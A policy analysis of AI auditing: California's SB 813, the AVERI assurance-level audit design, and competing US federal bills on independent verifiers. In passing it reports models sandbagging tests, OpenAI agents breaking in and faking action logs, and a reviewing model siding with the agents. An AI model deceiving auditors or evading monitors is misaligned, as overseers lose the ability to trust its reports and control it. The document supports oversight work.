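The version with the presumption stalled in committee in May 2025. McNerney removed the legal protection and added a state commission in January 2026, and the Senate passed that version 31 to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). By June the bill specified seven members:

- one representative of an AI business with more than 100 workers and one of a smaller AI business;
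- an academic with experience in AI safety research;
- a representative of civil society;
- a representative of workers' legal and economic interests;
- the president of the state accountancy board, or a delegate;
- the attorney general, or a delegate.

The commission would have written two sets of standards. Minimum compliance standards would help auditors decide whether a system met the requirements of state law. Advanced safety standards would identify systems that substantially exceeded those requirements, and IVOs would specialize in applying them.

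The Assembly committee made the basic case for such a body when it concluded that the main obstacle to independent audits was the absence of rules about who may conduct them, what standards auditors must apply and how the state can hold auditors to account, rather than a lack of interest. A registry mostly deals with the auditors themselves and does not set how much evidence an audit needs.

Suppose two auditors check a developer's claim that it tested a model for help with cyberattacks. One repeats a sample of the tests, while the other only reads the company's log. Both report no problems, and a customer who sees only their conclusions cannot tell that one had much better evidence. A standards board could require every auditor to repeat a sample. If an audit missed something serious, the board could raise the requirement without waiting for a new law. Because the board would not sell audits,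 it would gain nothing from making them easy.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported this plan for the commission to set standards and independent auditors to apply them. It argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could understand all the settings where AI is used, including hospitals, banks, schools and power grids. Established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Assembly committee suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft individual standards for it to consider. Working groups would address much of the Chamber's objection, because the commissioners would choose among experts' proposals rather than write every test themselves.

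The Chamber's complaint about procedure was harder to dismiss. The bill did not make clear whether the standards would be advisory or would in practice bind companies. It also did not specify whether the commission had to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed regulations and take public comments, and allows courts to review the regulations. Without those requirements, an unelected board could have created rules that courts and customers treated as binding. The committee suggested that McNerney require the commission to follow the act when adopting standards.

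TechNet feared conflicting state standards and pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. McNerney agreed to amendments requiring the commission to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar purposes. After Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the governor would have too much influence, McNerney also let legislative leaders appoint the civil society and worker representatives.

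### The commission's removal

Lawmakers removed the commission before the final votes on August 30. The Assembly approved the new version 67 to 6, and no senator voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). GovBuddy's summary still describes a commission, but the enacted text on the same page does not contain one. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office instead describes a voluntary framework run by the Government Operations Agency.

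Workers lost their guaranteed seat when the commission was eliminated. Labor organizations are now on a long list of groups that the agency must consult "as appropriate." The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but these groups need not include workers' representatives.

The final law keeps the instructions to use existing standards and avoid duplicate audits, but drops the duty to write the two sets of standards. Instead, the agency and its working groups will identify existing standards, and AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognized ones "to the extent appropriate standards are available." This removes the Chamber's worry that seven commissioners would be overstretched. It also means no state body has to write a standard for any part of an audit that lacks an adequate one.

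Regulations under AB 1405 must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, but SB 813 has no similar clause for the criteria used to designate IVOs. This omission matters less than it would have in 2025, when a designated certifier could have given companies a defense in court. It would matter more if a later law required companies to hire IVOs, as one draft federal bill would.

Virginia, which ordered its licensing study in HB 797, is moving more slowly. If the study finds no objective measures of AI risk, the state can decide not to license anyone. California must have its designation criteria ready by January 2028 whether or not such measures are found, and will rely on applicants to propose the measures.

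## A design for audits inside AI companies

Illinois and California have largely left auditors to work out how to examine an AI developer. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). A detailed proposal published that month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), sets out what auditors would need to see inside a company and how much confidence each level of access would justify.

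The paper has more than 40 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Some work for organizations that could gain business from audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813.

The design applies to developers whose models are at most a year behind the best available and who keep their models' weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The design does not cover companies that only build on someone else's model, like the vendor in the hospital example.

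### Why the audit covers the whole company

An evaluator can test a model correctly and still give a false impression of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines a well-controlled public product while the company uses a riskier model internally.
- The company later loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool, so the findings describe a setup that no longer exists.
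- A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but helps with the same task when software breaks it into many small steps.
- The company protects its public service well but keeps the weights on poorly defended servers. A thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

The auditor should study the company's models, computing hardware and management. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned. Interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip steps that the written policies require.

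The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents supports this approach. About 95% of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An audit of the company's public products would not have covered that model.

### The four categories of risk

Auditors would look for:

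- intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model for fraud or cyberattacks;
- unintended behavior, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files;
- failures of information security, such as theft of weights or customers' data;
- "emergent social phenomena," such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

This list is much broader than Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk and sets no minimum number of deaths per incident. The paper mentions false medical information among the failures developers need to prevent, so an auditor could ask why a model leaves allergies out of long patient records.

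Brundage and colleagues compared the categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm. The categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. This comparison is a reasonable check for everyday failures, but it cannot show whether the categories cover dangers that have not yet occurred. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

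In each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. A company that followed a weak framework would pass the Illinois audit, but the comparison with best practices could expose the framework's weakness.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year investigation could both end with "we found no serious problems." To help readers tell them apart, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates are the paper's projections from January 2026.

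| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

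Suppose a developer claims, "Our model weights are secure." What an auditor could establish about that claim depends on the level.

At level 1, the auditor mostly tests one AI system from the outside. It sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch off some safety filters. The company also supplies an organization chart, a few internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model, which the auditor mostly accepts without checking. After three weeks of testing, for example, the auditor could report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could not detect a hidden model or a policy that staff ignore. It could confirm that the company has a policy for securing the model's weights and someone in charge of it, but it would rely on the company's word that the policy works.

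Fortune (2026) describes this level as similar to the outside testing that AI companies already allow. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits.

A level 2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It gets partial access to the inside of the company's main systems, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of past incidents and of how managers made decisions. It also reads the company's full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks could reveal that a company was careless or published only its favorable results. The auditor still has to assume that its samples are representative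 and that nobody is actively deceiving it. For example, it could report that the protections worked on the servers it checked, but another server might hold a copy of the weights.

Level 3 would give several accredited auditors full access to every model, including the weights, and let them examine any system or decision. They would monitor the company for years and review major training runs and releases as they happened. They could check every place where the company stores its weights and learn quickly if the company weakened a protection. The audits would still depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Tampering with the monitoring, or with the chips before they arrived, might go unnoticed.

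At level 4, the auditors assume the company will try to cheat. Separate teams would make unannounced inspections and use logs that reveal any tampering. They would take some hardware apart to look for hidden changes, and would pay whistleblowers who reported thefts or undeclared computing power. The paper says governments may eventually need this level of certainty to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. The auditors could confirm the company's account of its security even if its managers had tried to fake the evidence. They could still miss a new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in the cryptography, so level 4 could not guarantee that the weights were safe.

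### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 at least very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. One obstacle is the difficulty of "compute accounting," or tracking all of a company's computing power to confirm that it was used as described. Without this accounting, an auditor cannot rule out a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues say it is technically hard to do well, and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

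Level 4 also needs tamper-evident records across the company's entire infrastructure and a way to verify what each chip has been doing. These methods need research and trial runs, and the organizational problems are large too. Level 3 calls for several accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Level 4 probably needs government involvement and may need auditors with security clearances. The 2027 dates assume significant investment starting soon after January 2026, so they are closer to goals than forecasts.

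For now, the authors recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A level 2 audit would cost about as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, or more.

The Illinois audit matches none of the levels. Its auditors will read internal documents that a level 1 auditor might never see, but they have no express right to the tests and interviews that level 1 includes.

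### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A leak of the weights would give away the whole model, and an auditor with several clients might carry secrets from one to another. Privacy laws and export controls also restrict who may see some of the material.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Before a merger, companies let "clean teams" read a competitor's confidential files but keep them out of decisions where they could misuse what they learned. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparable arrangements for AI audits. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on computers it monitors, and different auditors could examine different parts of the business so that few people saw everything. Contracts would make the auditors liable for leaks.

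The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that saw the questions could train the model to answer them. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

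Security rules can also make an audit harder to check. Under the proposed design, auditors would document their work so that someone else could repeat it, but Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and forbid copies. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly so that the company could not use them to delay the audit.

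### Findings that expire

Suppose an auditor approves a model in March, and in April the developer lets it read and send customers' email. The findings are still true of the March version, but a customer who relies on them in May could be badly misled.

Under the AVERI design, each finding would specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers use the model. If one of these changed significantly, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed it. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change from day to day.

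Illinois's yearly audit therefore works better for auditing a company's management than its models, which may change many times before the next report. It is hard to decide which changes are significant enough to review. Financial auditors have thresholds for significance, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. Auditors could not keep up with a review of every small update, but they would miss the email feature if they reviewed only new models.

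### Models that behave differently when tested

Some models may deliberately underperform in tests to avoid triggering safety restrictions, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions. In either case, an auditor could run the test properly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues propose several defenses. Auditors should keep their tests private and plant distinctive text in them, so that they can later detect whether a developer trained on them. They should also test versions of the model without safety filters, to learn what it could do if the filters failed. At level 2 and above, auditors would use information from inside the model to look for sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues list sandbagging among the behaviors that are hard to detect, so a level 2 audit would reduce the risk but not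 remove it.

The OpenAI investigation also showed that agents can tamper with the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the agent records it studied contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better ones. It had too much material to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. The four assurance levels mainly measure how well an auditor could detect deception by a company, and auditors will need similar protection against deception by the models.

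### What OpenAI let METR see and publish

AI companies now largely decide what outside assessors may do. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Developers negotiated confidential contracts with the rest and sometimes did not publish those evaluators' names. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described AI safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected.

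Outsiders had unusually deep access to OpenAI during METR's investigation, and METR published the terms. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

| | What METR got | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|
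| Records | Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters off, to analyze the records | The research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A look at OpenAI's own report before publication |
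| Scope | Seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why | How training produced the behavior, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the planned fixes were adequate |
| Publication | The right to describe the general scope and terms of the work | Control over any other nonpublic information, which OpenAI could redact |

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The company also added one of the seven questions, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

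METR's terms of access improved during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first shared about 285 agent records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the gaps in this material, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much larger set of records. METR substantially revised its report as a result. OpenAI made the decision to extend the investigation, and if it had ended the work after two days, the public would have received a less accurate account.

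OpenAI also influenced the published text. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. After feedback from OpenAI, METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR says on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

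This was an incident investigation rather than an audit, because METR did not check whether OpenAI had met any standard. METR had richer evidence than a level 1 auditor would normally get, but it had much less time and could not examine the company's wider practices. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and should trace misbehavior to its causes in training and judge whether the planned remedies would work.

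The AVERI design would give the company less control over the conclusions. The company could correct factual errors and respond to a draft, and the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public might see a redacted version or a summary. The report would have to state its assurance level and explain any omissions, including anything the company had refused to show the auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor that accepted weak terms.

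### Whether audits would protect companies more than people

An audit can help a company even if it doesn't change what the company does. Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court as one of the benefits to developers, and a favorable level 1 audit might sway a jury even if it never examined the feature that caused the harm.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for civil liberties, shares this concern. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people" and could miss the most important sources of risk or the harms that affect people most.

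To avoid this, CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025) calls for impartial assessors who face no limits on what they investigate or how they describe their findings. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not meet that condition, because it restricted the questions and let the company redact the answers. The AVERI design comes closer. Auditors could choose their own methods and widen an investigation if they found something unexpected, but they could examine everything only at level 3 and above.

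CDT also worries about which harms auditors will look for. Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may overlook civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). AVERI's four categories are wider but do not mention discrimination. An auditor could count a model's unfair rejection of job applicants as unintended behavior, but might not think to test for it.

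The same article reports two warnings from CDT. The first is that rules could become "regulatory moats," protecting large companies because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. The second is about capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess. The cost estimates make the first warning plausible, since a new developer might struggle to pay $1 million for a level 2 audit, which Anthropic could easily afford.

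Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives for companies to comply. An auditor might discover that a developer's model weights are easy to steal, but someone else would have to make the developer protect them.

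## Plans for a federal body in the United States

Under the Illinois and California laws, an auditor who finds a dangerous model can describe the danger but cannot keep the model off the market. Several plans for a national body would give someone the power to do that, but Congress has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the White House has persuaded six companies to promise to hire auditors.

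The table compares the plans on four questions. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from who does the testing.

| Plan and version | Who tests | Who sets the standard | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's proposal, if it works like FINRA | The body's own staff | The body, with a federal agency's approval | The industry | The body, subject to federal review |
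| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | Licensed IVOs | CAISI | Congress and fees fund CAISI | A court, at the request of an attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision, late 2026 | IVOs | No binding federal safety standard | Probably developers, as in the July version | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft, published October 16, 2026 | Registered private evaluators | The bill lists the risks that count | Developers may pay | A court, at the government's request |
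| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2, 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | The government | Probably taxpayers | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act, December 3, 2026 | IVOs | A new Commerce Department regulator | Probably developers | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| White House accord, deadlines of December 3, 2026 | An auditor each company hires | Each company | Each company | Nobody |

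Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model could help criminals shut down a power grid, but the developer still plans to release it. MONITOR would require the developer to get approval first, while the other bills would let it go ahead unless an official or a court stepped in. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If the regulator could not decide, the developer would have to wait under MONITOR but could release the model under the other bills.

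### A regulator paid for by the industry

Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for its inspectors. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

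A body for AI built on this model could pay its staff far more than the government does, and developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor because there would be only one. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can act against any one of them with little risk to its budget. A body funded entirely by five or six AI developers would have less freedom to do that.

FINRA failed seriously in the case of Allen Stanford, whose companies sold certificates of deposit as part of a fraud of about $7 billion that lasted until 2009. FINRA's own review that year found that it had received credible warnings about the certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Industry funding may not have been the cause. The SEC is a public body, and its inspector general later found that its staff had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997.

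The law also limits what a private regulator can do. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body on the same model might likewise need a federal agency to confirm any order that stopped a release.

Congress chose another structure for corporate audits in 2002, after the Enron scandal, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the accounting firms that audit companies, sets auditing standards and inspects samples of the firms' work, but does not audit companies itself. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers, so the accounting firms do not control its budget.

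Staff at KPMG, an accounting firm the PCAOB oversees, obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly from a board employee who was seeking a job at the firm. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator would have to protect its test questions from similar leaks.

### Licensed verifiers

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act resemble the PCAOB model, because the government would license and supervise private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

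Under that draft, IVOs would monitor developers continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. A supportive opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues against having the government do the testing itself, because "the tests don't exist yet." Competing private firms might well invent them sooner. But without those tests, CAISI would find it hard to tell a competent applicant from an incompetent one.

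Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier AI rules into a separate bill in July. The text of July 22, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), explains in detail how licensed verification could work. It has two tiers:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could also interview staff and examine systems.
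- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need an IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

Both tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a company that had spent $20 billion on training but sold nothing would face neither kind of audit. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

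An IVO would apply an unusual standard, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. For example, it might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. There is no accepted way to do this calculation, and each IVO would propose its own methods, so two IVOs could disagree about the same model, as they could in California.

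Other parts of the July text address weaknesses in the Illinois law. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. It would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to search thoroughly for problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

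An IVO that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes what could follow:

1. The secretary could issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or use inside the company. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order would expire after 45 days.
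2. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.
3. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. Breaking the audit rules would cost up to $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a single continuing violation could cost it roughly 5% of its revenue under the first penalty and 0.5% under the second. A developer could more easily ignore Illinois's fine because it is charged only once.

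The July bill, H.R. 9925, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues write that the revision still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models. They call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

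### Approval before release, and government testers

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His MONITOR Act, announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would leave testing to IVOs but require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

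The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the developer released it or began using it internally. Each model would have to meet government standards. Testing before internal use would cover models like the unreleased one behind most of OpenAI's July break-in. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft also includes a liability rule for harm to third parties.

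The bill comes from three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Stockbrokers do partly police themselves through FINRA, but a federal agency oversees them and can overrule them.

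A narrower bill from July would deal only with emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power is of little use unless someone notices the danger in time, which the testers in the other plans are meant to do.

### Anthropic's draft

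Anthropic confidentially circulated its own bill in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

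The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Next Web reported that the government would have to prove its case in court and that evaluators would not need a license.

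Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill would be much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The main difference is that FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterward, while Anthropic's draft would leave the developer free to release the model until the government won in court. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. One benefit of requiring the government to go to court is that it would stop an administration from blocking a company's model for political reasons.

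### The White House's SI Force

The Super Intelligence (SI) Force is the Trump administration's AI task force. It adopted its charter in October 2026, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, who oversees the US spy agencies as director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the administration. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord contained four commitments without dates, and on December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from the White House's statement.

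| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

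No statute requires companies to keep these promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding," and Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary. A company that missed a deadline would face no penalty under the accord. It might still worry about its relations with the government, because the administration already runs something close to an approval system for new models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

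Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The company will write those standards itself, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could keep every promise on the list by signing a contract with an auditor in December and adopting weak standards in January.

The accord may still produce the first results. Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, and by then six large companies may have had auditors for a year. If the companies publish the auditors' names, terms of access and findings, lawmakers will learn a lot about what such audits can do. None of the published deadlines covers those disclosures.

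### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture, which CDT warned about, can happen without bribery, for example when a verifier depends on a few clients, an inspector hopes for a job at a developer, or officials have to rely on the companies to explain the technology.

To guard against this, the July FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding, show that they were independent of the AI industry and audit their own staff for conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent. But each developer would choose its own IVO, as companies choose their financial auditors. Only a few developers would be large enough to need one, so losing a single client could ruin a small IVO.

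The regulator could collect fees from all the developers and assign an IVO to each, so that no developer could replace its IVO for being critical. Government evaluators would not depend on clients, but they might still hope for jobs at the companies. The KPMG case suggests that any of these bodies would need strict rules on when its staff may move to a developer.

### Staff and money

The top salary on the standard federal pay scale is just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay some researchers millions. Supporters of IVOs see this as a reason to use private firms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill uses specialists' expertise and greater capacity while leaving Commerce to set the licensing criteria.

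The government would still need experts even if private bodies did the testing. Under the July text, the under secretary would have to decide within 180 days how to judge applicants' methods, and later decide when an IVO's methods were obsolete. Someone in the department would also have to read urgent referrals and advise the secretary whether to suspend a model.

The bill offers little help with this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes that criticism in its title, and the sponsors' own summary lists no funding for the new office. The fees the bill would collect from large developers cover only the cost of registering them. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Even that would not go far if government staff did the testing,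 since 300 evaluators at an assumed $300,000 a year each, including benefits and office space, would use up $90 million and leave little for computing power.

### Political control

All three current bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The department already has an AI center, which a November report calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center is supposed to be independent, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

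A White House that controlled the testers could clear a friendly company's model or delay a critic's. Approval systems are especially vulnerable because officials could hurt a company just by delaying a decision. To limit that risk, MONITOR would need firm deadlines and written reasons for its decisions. FRONTIER's emergency orders would be harder to abuse, since the secretary would have to make a written finding, defend it at a hearing and report each order to Congress. None of these safeguards would help if the secretary ignored a real danger, but IVOs would have to refer imminent risks, which would at least leave a record that Congress could request.

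Moving the regulator outside the department would reduce the president's control but not end it. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and removed its chair in 2021, a few months after a change of administration.

### Delay before the powers begin

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, government evaluators might not have to start testing until December 2028.

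The July FRONTIER Act could be just as slow. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable license. Even if the first license came on the day the rules were finished, developers might not have to hire an IVO until 18 months after enactment. The yearly compliance audits would start after one year.

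Some delay is unavoidable because neither the staff nor the methods are ready, but a law could still start parts of the system sooner. Developers could give the government their existing test results and incident records within weeks. Evaluators could begin with one or two kinds of test, such as tests involving cyberattacks, before the full standards were finished.

### The dispute over state laws

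Lawmakers have disagreed more over pre-emption than over the design of the audits. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that these could include the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The July bill had a narrower clause, and its sponsors' summary mentions no three-year limit. The clause would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits or incident reports, and the summary lists the same three laws as targets. States could still have regulated deployers such as hospitals, and protected children.

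AI companies have generally wanted one national rule. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed copying the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company has said it will rewrite that part. In September, senators were negotiating a similar trade (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies would owe a duty of care and the government could block unsafe models, but federal law would override state AI laws.

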